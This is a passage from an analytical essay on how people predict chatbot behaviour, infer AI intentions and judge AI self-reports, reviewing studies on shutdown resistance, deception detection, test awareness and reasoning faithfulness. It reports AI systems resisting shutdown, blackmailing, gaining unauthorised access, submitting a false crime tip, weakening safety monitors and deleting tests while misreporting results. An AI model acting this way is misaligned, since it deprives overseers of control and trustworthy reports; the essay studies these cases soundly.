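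The robot had no working vision, and the researchers decided where it would point, so the 26 per cent doesn't mean that people are usually wrong about robots. If the researchers had made it act like a person with ordinary eyesight, 17 of the same 23 glances, or 74 per cent, would have been correct. The experiment shows that people tend to start by assuming a robot has human abilities, and how accurate their expectations are depends on the robot.

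It's also unclear what the viewers learned. The robot behind the blackout curtain always pointed to where the ball was, and the robot behind the transparent curtain always pointed to where it had been. Viewers could have learned either rule without forming any opinion about the robot's eyesight, like the person in Datteri's example who expects the vacuum cleaner to follow a fixed rule. Turning the robot's back to the baskets could test this. People who had decided that it could see through cloth should then expect it to fail, while people who had learned only the rule should expect it to point as before.

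Thellman and Ziemke also tested whether it helps to tell people what a robot can do. They showed another 65 people three videos, and half first read a sentence or two about the robot's abilities, for example that it could see through things people can't. The informed group made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63 per cent), and the others made 16 out of 36 (44 per cent). A gap of that size would turn up about one time in ten even if the information made no difference. The information clearly helped only with the blackout curtain.

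The study gives some reason to doubt that a short notice will correct people's expectations by itself. However, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from explanations, because on average only 38 per cent of the participants in a trial made a usable glance.

Chatbots raise a similar problem, because their appearance doesn't show what information they have. One may have access to last week's conversation and the web, while another that looks the same has neither. Someone who writes "as I told you yesterday" is assuming that the chatbot remembers what a person would. People may also find it harder to learn from their mistakes with a chatbot than with the robot. The mistake is obvious when the robot points to the wrong basket, but a chatbot with no record of yesterday's conversation may still give a plausible reply.

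### What a chatbot can answer

People can't try a chatbot on every task before relying on it, so they try a few and use what they see to predict how it will do on others, as they would with a new colleague. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalisation function.

They explain why it matters with two imaginary models. The first can answer only arithmetic questions, and gets them all right. The second can also answer every question about multivariable calculus, but none about single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model is better by any ordinary test, but a user who tries them both may rightly conclude that the first can do only arithmetic and wrongly conclude that the second can do any mathematics. If she then gives the first model only arithmetic, and the second equal numbers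 of all three kinds of question, the first will get everything right and the second will get a third wrong.

To see how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked them to repeat the estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard sets of tests for language models. They didn't name a model, so people couldn't rely on its reputation.

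For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates didn't change, but when they did, the changes followed a pattern. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of the two questions whether people would change their estimate. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT would identify the pair that had about 81 per cent of the time. A method based only on whether the model people were judging had answered the earlier question correctly would do so 60 per cent of the time.

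According to BERT's predictions, wrong answers change people's minds about a model 46 per cent of the time, and right answers 32 per cent. If a model fails a basic question about colour, people doubt its ability in chemistry, but a correct answer doesn't raise their opinion of that ability. This reasoning would make sense for a person, because anybody who knows advanced chemistry can answer simple questions about colours. It works less well for chatbots, which sometimes get easy questions wrong and hard ones right.

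Vafa and colleagues then checked the expectations against the answers of eight language models. They used BERT to estimate what people would expect of each model, and scored each expectation like this:

$$\ell_{\alpha}(y,b)=yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *b* is the probability a person gives that the model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss out on a right one. Someone who gives the model an 80 per cent chance scores 0.8 if it answers correctly and 0.2 × α if it doesn't. Vafa and colleagues added up the scores and divided by the highest possible total.

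The value of α represents how cautious a person is about using the model. With α = 1, she uses it whenever she thinks it is more likely than not to be right, and with α = 99, only if she is at least 99 per cent sure. The table gives scores for five of the eight models. A higher score means that people's expectations matched the model's performance better.

| How sure the person must be | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
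|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of these models, has the best score in the first two rows and the worst of all eight models in the last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because a few good answers make people overconfident.

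I think this conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify.

At the 99 per cent level, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong. GPT-4's score means that people would have given it roughly a 62 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly. The figure for Alpaca, a much weaker model, is about 61 per cent, so people would have been almost equally overconfident about both. The score also depends little on how many questions each model gets wrong. GPT-4 could answer more of them, so a cautious person who relied on it might still have ended up with fewer bad answers. The researchers used BERT's estimates to work out which questions people would give a model, so nobody in the study made those choices.

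The survey also produced direct examples of people generalising wrongly. People who saw a model answer a question about household income and spending became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 (70B) got the arithmetic wrong after answering the first question correctly. The model also kept track of football players swapping positions in one question but failed an almost identical one.

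Models from 2023 made these mistakes, but current chatbots rarely do, so the result is hard to apply today. An expectation that was too high in 2023 may now be too low. People's expectations also don't necessarily rise as models improve. In Chen and colleagues' surveys, ratings of language models' cognitive capacities fell between late 2024 and the summer of 2025, while the models were getting better.

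Some newer evidence suggests that experts can tell which questions will be hard for language models. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and had human experts rate the difficulty and feasibility of each prediction. The models were right more often on questions that the experts rated as easier and more feasible, but the models' own confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. This evidence is indirect, because the experts were judging the questions and not forecasting what a particular chatbot would do. It still suggests that what seems hard to a specialist is often hard for a language model too, despite the odd failures that Vafa and colleagues collected.

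### What a chatbot is like

People also form an idea of a chatbot's character. Someone who calls it agreeable or conscientious is predicting how it will behave, for example that it will give way in an argument or check its work. Testing the prediction requires observing whether the chatbot does these things, but researchers have often compared people's impressions with something other than its behavior.

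In November 2026 Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz published an experiment on 70 people and seven language models, including two versions of ChatGPT. According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), the people and the models filled in standard personality questionnaires and wrote short descriptions of themselves in German. Ten human judges and six language models then read the descriptions, rated the writers' personalities and guessed which writers were human.

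The human judges correctly told humans from chatbots 83 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the models. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*, both groups recognised 95 per cent of the human texts, but the human judges identified 71 per cent of the machine-written ones and the models only 38 per cent. Eight of the ten human judges said they had relied partly on length, since the chatbots wrote more. When the researchers reduced the differences in length, the human judges' accuracy fell to 74 per cent, so part of their skill depended on length, which developers could easily change.

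Judging personality was harder. The human judges' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the writers' questionnaire answers, so they accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in those answers. The models did slightly better, at 0.33. Both groups did better than chance on six of the seven traits, but not on narcissism. Press accounts disagree about whose personalities were judged. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the judges inferred the traits of the human writers, while Nautilus reports that people could recognise traits such as openness in AI-written text. In either case, the ratings were scored against questionnaire answers, not against the writer's actual behaviour.

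Personality traits are a reasonable guide to how people will behave, and psychologists have long used them to predict it, but they are a bad guide to how chatbots will behave. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found that the traits chatbots report don't reliably predict their behaviour. One possible reason is that the questionnaires were made for humans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, therefore built a questionnaire around what language models do and gave its 300 items to 25 models. The answers still didn't predict the models' behaviour. Someone whose view of a chatbot's personality matches its questionnaire answers exactly could therefore still be wrong about how it will treat them.

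Some test questions make little sense for a chatbot. Science News' *Are AI chatbot ‘personalities’ in the eye of the beholder?* describes a test that asked chatbots what they would do if an anxious friend wanted them to hold hands. GPT-4o chose to hold the friend's hands, and Claude chose to listen and suggest breathing techniques. GPT-4o has no hands, so its answer can't predict what it would do. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection. They checked chatbots' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the answers fully met none of them.

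Ziang Xiao told Science News that a user's view of a chatbot matters more than the chatbot's description of itself. Xiao's team created 500 chatbots with distinct personalities and found that the two often differed. If a chatbot's description of itself is a poor guide to its behaviour, this difference doesn't show that the users misjudged it. The users had seen some of the chatbot's behaviour, so their impressions might predict it better than the chatbot's own description.

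Another possible standard is the personality the chatbot was told to have. In an earlier experiment that Communications of the ACM reported, people could generally tell whether a model was supposed to be extroverted or agreeable, but were worse at telling whether it was supposed to be conscientious. That makes sense, because a few lines of text can show friendliness but not whether somebody finishes a job properly. People who rely on a chatbot for work have more reason to care about conscientiousness than friendliness.

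In the Mainz experiment, people also judged the chatbots more favourably than the human writers on all five main personality traits, most of all on emotional stability, as Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil* reports. A calm tone may well give an impression of emotional stability, but it doesn't show that the chatbot will behave the same way tomorrow or when somebody words a request differently. Goldstein and Levinstein considered this kind of inconsistency the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have goals.

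### What a chatbot will do

Vafa and colleagues' survey covered only whether answers were correct or incorrect. It can't show how well people predict other behavior, such as whether a chatbot will refuse a request or an agent will take a certain action.

Refusals would make a convenient test, because a simple rule and an attributed aim can lead to different predictions. Suppose a user asks how to "kill" a process on her computer, meaning to stop a program. Someone who thinks the chatbot refuses any request containing a violent word will expect a refusal, while someone who thinks it wants to avoid helping people do harm will expect an ordinary answer. If the second person predicts better over many such requests, attributing the aim is more useful for predicting refusals than the simple rule.

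*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model's beliefs can be used to predict its decisions. The researchers inferred what the model believed from some of its responses, such as its estimates of how likely something was, then used a statistical model instead of a person to predict its decisions. By the same logic, a chatbot that thinks it will almost certainly rain should advise someone to take an umbrella. The method worked much better for more capable models than for less capable ones.

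This is encouraging for interpretationists because it suggests that the behaviour of capable models follows a pattern that people could describe by ascribing beliefs. It doesn't show that users find this pattern, since the statistical model learned from a large, orderly set of responses, while a user has only a few conversations and her habits of dealing with people to go on.

This result is more consistent with the failure of the personality questionnaires than it might seem. A chatbot's estimate of the chance of rain is used to predict its decision on that same matter, whereas its claim to be conscientious is supposed to cover everything it does. Our expectations would probably be more accurate if we based them on what a chatbot has said about the question at hand rather than on how it describes itself, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

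Expectations that are accurate for a chatbot in conversation may be wrong once it can act. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that what a language model writes about an imagined situation is weak evidence of what it will do when it has tools and a real task. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers took a badly behaved model and trained it further with a standard method based on human preferences. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. A programmer who has had months of courteous and sensible conversations with a chatbot may therefore know less than she thinks about what it will do when a test fails and it has permission to edit her files.

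## Can anyone tell what a chatbot intended?

Suppose the agent does delete the failing tests and then reports that all the remaining tests pass. The programmer may conclude that it meant to fool her, but it may have judged that the tests were out of date, or thought that deleting them would satisfy her request to "make the tests pass". To decide between these explanations, she has to work out what the agent believed and wanted, and the usual methods work less well on a chatbot than on a person or even a dog.

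### Beliefs, desires and actions

People infer intentions by fitting together beliefs, desires and actions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) call these three the intentional triad in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Anyone who knows two of them can usually make a good guess at the third. If a hungry dog takes a sandwich only after its owner leaves the room, we infer from its desire and its action that it thinks nobody is watching. If a man knows that the last train leaves at 11:00 and orders another drink at 10:55, we infer that he doesn't much want to catch it.

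We can interpret animals' behaviour by starting from their desires, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain most of what they do. We have no such list for chatbots. Training rewards a model for predicting text accurately, but that doesn't mean that the model wants to predict text. Similarly, natural selection favoured rabbits that had many descendants, but rabbits don't think about how many descendants they will have. A chatbot's beliefs are no easier to establish, because a sentence or two in the prompt can change what it treats as true.

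When we know neither the agent's beliefs nor its desires, different combinations of the two can explain the same action. The agent may have thought the tests were wrong and wanted a working program, or thought they were right and wanted only to pass them. The programmer can narrow this down by restarting the agent and telling it that the tests are correct. It should then leave them alone if it wants a working program, but has no reason to if it wants only to pass. Smith and colleagues accept interpretationism, so they think the right combination is the one that best predicts what the agent does, as far as there is a right one.

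### Stick insects, opossums and poker players

Smith and colleagues adapt three levels of deception from a 1986 book on animals and people edited by Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson, and call them passive, conditioned and tactical. A stick insect deceives birds passively, by looking like a twig, and can't do otherwise. An opossum's deception is conditioned, because it plays dead only when something threatens it, though instinct is enough to explain this. A poker player's bluff is tactical, because she bases it on what she expects her opponent to think and would play differently if she expected him to see through it.

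It is often hard to tell whether deceptive behaviour is automatic, like an opossum playing dead, or intended, like a poker player's bluff. Some dogs whine at the door as if they needed the toilet, then play in the garden once let out. Such a dog may understand that whining gives its owner a false belief, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. We can test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on exactly as before, it has probably just learned a habit. Shanahan and colleagues' test with the dishonest car dealer works in the same way.

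Researchers have also trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues think that this model is probably more like the opossum, because it can give those answers without any view about what Alice will believe. The difference matters for safety because developers can find and correct a habit with ordinary testing, but a system that deceives strategically may behave well whenever it expects them to be watching.

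### A reflex, a role or a mistake

To check a lie detector for chatbots, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that many of the examples in use had other explanations.

Some behaviour that looks strategic may be habit. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities but penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have planned this to hide its favouritism, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but the summaries fit both explanations.

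Other apparent lies may be role-play. One test of honesty casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents after an incident that nobody else knows about. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, which the test would count as dishonest. But it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its face calm, as if it were writing a scene in a novel, so it may have been writing a character's lie without trying to deceive the user.

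The researchers also asked several models whether prompts like this one were likely to come up in real use. Larger and newer models mostly answered that they were not. The researchers then asked Gemini for the most likely job of each prompt's writer. It very often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer, but rarely for prompts from real products. The questions themselves may have made the prompts seem artificial, so the answers don't show that Gemini had noticed anything artificial while it was playing the agent.

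A false statement can also be sincere if the prompt has changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a chatbot made by Alibaba, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again after scenarios like the one with the President. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie.

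They considered whether Gemini was just following its instructions closely, and rejected this because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. That is only moderately good evidence, because a model that followed instructions to the letter might also drop a pretence when asked and keep an identity that nobody had called a pretence.

### What actions can add

If a woman says she left her keycard at home and then takes it out of her bag to open the door, we have good reason to doubt what she said. A chatbot that only talks takes no actions that we could compare with its words. We can easily get it to contradict itself, but we then have no obvious way to tell which statement it believes. Asking more questions often helps with an honest speaker, but a system keeping up a lie would presumably lie again.

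Smith and colleagues think a plan to deceive in a model's reasoning text is usually clear enough to justify the label "deceptive". However, researchers who relied on reasoning text alone would label deception as honest whenever the plan was not written down.

An agent's actions can reveal beliefs that it doesn't state. If an agent says a file is harmless but opens it only on an isolated machine, it is acting as though the file might be dangerous. Smith and colleagues therefore hope to learn more from agents than from chatbots that only talk, though they warn that realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations for an agent's behavior.

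Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows why a model's actions matter as evidence of its beliefs. In July, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests, apparently because the models believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic based this explanation on the models' reasoning text. In September, it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

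By then its researchers had restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. If Claude Mythos 5 had gone ahead because it thought nothing real was at stake, signs that the systems were real should have held it back. Those signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to do so.

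So the assumption that Opus 4.7 stated helps explain what it did. The belief that Mythos 5 stated explains much less, but it has some relevance, because the model stopped when nothing could support the belief any longer.

### Why did models resist being shut down?

In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. While working through a series of maths problems, the models received a warning that the machine would shut down if they requested the next problem. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown.

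One explanation is that the models wanted to survive. Another is that they wanted to finish the maths they had been asked to do, which they couldn't do once the machine was off. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* by rewording the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and running each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told the model | Share of runs in which it complied |
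|---|---|
| Asking for the next problem will shut down the machine | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that this may happen and that it should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down now that the maths answers are in | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure looks worse than it is, because the researchers had not yet told the model to allow a shutdown and counted it as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away. A model that first tried to hand in its answers early or save its work counted as not complying. In some later runs, the model treated doing nothing as the way to accept the shutdown, so the researchers also clarified that it should keep asking for problems.

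The last two rows are the most informative. If the model had wanted to survive, it should have resisted more when threatened with being wiped, and it should have kept resisting after finishing the maths. It did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in 500 runs with the clarified instructions and 500 runs with the shutdown after the maths.

These results are stronger evidence against a strong wish to survive in this setting than against a weak one. If a wish to survive had made the model resist in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. At a resistance rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 37 per cent. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that there may be a mild preference for survival, and that resistance might return in another setting. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced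 resistance but did not eliminate it, and the Google DeepMind team found that Palisade's wording also worked less well than theirs in their version of the test.

In the second row, the researchers had plainly told the model to allow the shutdown, but in 16 per cent of runs it did something else first, so "ambiguity" doesn't fully describe what happened. Its reasoning text in those runs always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. It seems to have understood the instruction and given the maths more weight.

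One reader of the study objected that this is what people should worry about. The reader argued that a model that works out that it can't finish its task if it's turned off could apply the same reasoning to almost any task, and that an explicit instruction may only override that reasoning, not remove it. One of the researchers replied that the goal of finishing this task explains all the results, so there is no need to assume that training also produced a general tendency towards self-preservation. The reader answered that the model doesn't need a separate tendency, because it only has to apply the same reasoning to other tasks.

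Both explanations fit these experiments, but they lead to different predictions about longer tasks in which nobody has told the model which instruction comes first. The results do count against the claim that the model resisted because it wanted to live, though many people would naturally describe it that way.

Claude blackmailed people in some shutdown tests, and Anthropic traced this to internet writing in its training data about evil AIs that want to preserve themselves, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That may explain where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't settle whether Claude wanted to preserve itself. If Claude was only imitating those stories, it should resist shutdown mainly in scenes that resemble them, whereas a system that wanted to survive should also resist a routine restart after a maths quiz.

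### When the model suspects a test

We also don't know whether Gemini believed that anybody was going to shut it down. In a third of the runs in which it failed to comply with the original instructions, its reasoning text suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. After advance notice, there were far fewer failures, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89 per cent of them. A model that treats the message as a puzzle to solve may not be resisting shutdown in any meaningful sense.

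Evidence of this kind is easy to exaggerate. In another study, models judged fairly well which conversation transcripts came from tests, and the researchers concluded that the models often know when somebody is testing them. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Gemini's remarks are better evidence because they were unprompted and about its own situation.

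If a model suspects that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test becomes a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere. It might behave worse in real use if it behaved well because it suspected somebody was watching, or better if it misbehaved because it thought nothing was real. When Anthropic gave newer Claude models a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, they took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, the company was cautious about inferring how the models would behave in real settings.

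### Lessons from the chimpanzees

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a young chimpanzee, Washoe. She learned 132 signs in a few years, and signed "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan. By the late 1970s many researchers believed apes were learning language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a request for an orange, made up of sixteen signs in no grammatical order.

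Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think research on AI scheming has made similar mistakes. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want. They criticise the research for relying on striking anecdotes, omitting control conditions, failing to say what would count as scheming, and describing results in mental terms that the evidence doesn't support.

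Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a report that models cheated at chess. They accept that OpenAI's o3 was cheating when it tried to rewrite the position, which it did in 74 per cent of its games. But the report also counted unexpected moves as cheating because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, when they could just be bad moves.

They also suggest a control for the shutdown studies, which is to tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. The model may waver between the two. This conflict has the same form as the one between finishing the maths and shutting down, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity. If models wavered just as much over desserts, the shutdown studies would be evidence about how models handle conflicting instructions, not about survival. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment is a similar control that keeps the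 shutdown and removes the conflict.

The criticisms of anecdotes and missing controls seem right, except that a single failure is enough to refute a developer's claim that a model never does something. A single failure doesn't show how often the model will do it or why. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a tennis player who calls a good serve "out". She may have made a mistake, and we would need to see whether she keeps doing it before calling her a cheat.

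Their advice that researchers use mental terms cautiously is more open to dispute. They give it partly because a chatbot can play many parts. Playing a gangster doesn't make an actor one, or tell us how he behaves at home. The best reply is that this supports using mental terms about the character. If the assistant is a character with fairly steady goals, we need to know those goals, because we meet that character in nearly every conversation and it has no equivalent of the actor's life at home.

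Mental terms are also hard to avoid because, as Smith and colleagues point out, calling something strategic deception already describes it in terms of beliefs and aims. Comparing the model to an actor is a much stronger objection to experiments that ask it to play a ruthless trading program than to those that keep its usual assistant character.

### Two puzzles from 2026

Unstaged incidents avoid the problem of contrived scenarios but lack controls. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the site's form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal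 data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

Claude had seen nobody, so the tip was false. A person who wrote it would almost certainly be trying to mislead the police, but Claude may have been trying only to complete a realistic example, without considering that a detective might read it. We could test this by running the task again with forms for lost cats and restaurant bookings. If Claude invented suitable details for all of them, we could explain the tip without assuming that it wanted to mislead the police. We could also tell Claude that detectives read every submission and see whether it still invented details.

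Anthropic said most of the incidents it reported that day involved persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). That doesn't obviously fit Claude's false crime tip, since no instruction prohibited it from submitting the form.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI said later in October that some of its agents had read too much into routine instructions and weakened safety monitoring. The company said it had no satisfying explanation and couldn't yet tell whether the agents were overzealous or tended to evade monitoring.

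### Behaviour first, or the inside first?

Researchers can also look for an intention inside the model, the approach Goldstein and Levinstein were hopeful about. They list what a belief or intention does, then look for an internal state that does those things.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this approach can't tell similar mental states apart unless researchers also study behaviour in many different situations. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and base every argument on it, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while what we accept depends on what we are trying to do. A probe that finds a state marked "true" inside a model may have found either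 a belief or something the model only accepts.

Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation hardly changed with the evidence and suited its task, so it seems more like something the model accepted than something it believed. Researchers learned this by changing the evidence and observing the model's behavior. Their examination of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements might not match its internal state.

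Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about intentions. The philosopher Iwan Williams looked for internal states in language models that work like intentions. He found some that guide what the model writes and concern words at least ten steps ahead. He was less sure that they involve commitment, because after a model has chosen a word to end a line of verse, a rival word can still influence how it writes the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people who have settled on a plan often keep a backup. To tell whether the rival word is a backup or a sign that the model isn't committed, we would need to see what the model does when its first choice stops working.

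One recommendation is to use severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The original shutdown experiment wasn't a severe test of whether models want to survive, because a model that only wanted to finish its maths would also have resisted shutdown. Asking for a shutdown after the maths was a much better test.

Examining a model's internals is still worthwhile, because a model skilled at deception would behave well whenever a situation looked like a test, and its behaviour alone might never reveal the deception. But to train a probe to recognise deception, researchers need examples of it, which they have to identify from what models do and write.

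Smith and colleagues add that deception may have no single internal sign. A chess program can often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without any part of the program representing this tactic, because all its moves come from a general search. Deception could likewise be a real pattern in a model's behaviour without a single mechanism producing it. If researchers do find a candidate mechanism, they can alter it and see whether the behaviour changes, as others did with Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

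## Are chatbots' reports about themselves accurate?

If a friend says she is tired, we normally believe her. She would probably say something else if she felt fine, and she can tell how she feels in a way that we can't, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. A hungry man knows he is hungry without watching himself, while everyone else has to judge from his face, his words or a medical measurement.

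Chatbots describe themselves as readily as people do, saying how sure they are, why they gave an answer and what they will do next. If we could trust these reports as we trust a friend's, we could find out why a coding agent deleted tests by asking it.

### Would it say so anyway?

Shevlin argues in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that we should be more careful with chatbots' talk about inner states. People constantly write about their beliefs, moods and plans, so a model that learned to write as they do would talk about inner states whether or not it had any. Training is therefore already a good explanation for the talk, and adding real states to the explanation is unnecessary at best. At worst, it requires a coincidence between the states the model has and those its training would have led it to describe anyway. Shevlin calls this problem causal redundancy.

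Shevlin thinks this argument, which is about where the words in a report came from, casts more doubt on chatbots' reports than on people's. People learn mental words by dealing with the world and with each other. For example, a parent says "you're tired" when a child is rubbing her eyes, which ties the word to the state. Pre-training on text has no obvious equivalent. Shevlin rejects the separate argument that text prediction already explains everything a chatbot does.

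The argument weakens the evidence but doesn't show that the reports are false. A company may play its callers a recording that says their call is important, and would play it whatever it thought of them. Callers therefore can't tell from the recording whether their call is important, though it may be.

A report tells us more about a state the more likely the report is when the state is present than when it is absent. Suppose a friend says she is tired on eight out of ten evenings when she is, and on one out of ten when she isn't. Hearing her say it multiplies the odds that she is tired by eight. If a chatbot says it enjoyed the conversation nine times out of ten regardless of its internal state, hearing it say so leaves the odds unchanged. To work out how much a real chatbot's report should change the odds, researchers need a way to know its state without asking it, and ideally a way to change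 that state.

Researchers have examined the internal activity behind one ordinary report, "I don't know". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default. When the model read a name it knew well, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activity representing a known name switched this default off. The name Michael Batkin didn't have this effect, so the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially switched on activity representing a "known answer", the model stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

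Training produced the words "I don't know", but it also linked them to an internal state, so the causal redundancy argument fails for this report. The link is imperfect, and the model may make something up when it detects a familiar name but has no other information about the person.

Claudius, a copy of Claude that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine business in its offices, is at the other extreme. It said that it had visited an address in person to arrange restocking and that it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claudius had no body, and as Shevlin points out, nothing it could do corresponded to what it said. The causal redundancy argument fits this case, since a shopkeeper in a novel might well say the same. Claudius's claims were not necessarily lies, because, as Smith and colleagues stress, a false statement may involve no intention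 to deceive.

The argument therefore has to be tested separately for different reports. Researchers have mostly studied four kinds:

- why the model gave an answer
- how it carried out a task
- what is going on inside it at the moment
- what it tends to do, or is going to do

### Why it gave an answer

In a classic 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose B on the new question too, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. Such explanations are unfaithful because they leave out what produced the answer.

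Those models wrote out their reasoning only because someone asked them to. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six types of hint to the questions, such as a remark about which answer was right. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned using the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

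These figures let us calculate how much we learn when a model's reasoning text doesn't mention a hint. Suppose we think there is an even chance that a hint swayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then find that its reasoning text doesn't mention the hint. Even if we generously assume that it never mentions a hint that made no difference, the chance that the hint swayed it falls only from 50 to 43 per cent.

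For some newer models, not mentioning a hint would be much stronger evidence that the hint hadn't swayed the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint swayed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. At the top rate, if there were an even chance that a hint had swayed an answer, learning that the model didn't mention it would lower that chance to about 9 per cent. Acknowledgement depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. It also depended on the type of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5 per cent of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

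The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Three automatic methods of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases. A difference of that size could easily reorder the models in the middle of the ranking, but it is too small to make the worst model the best.

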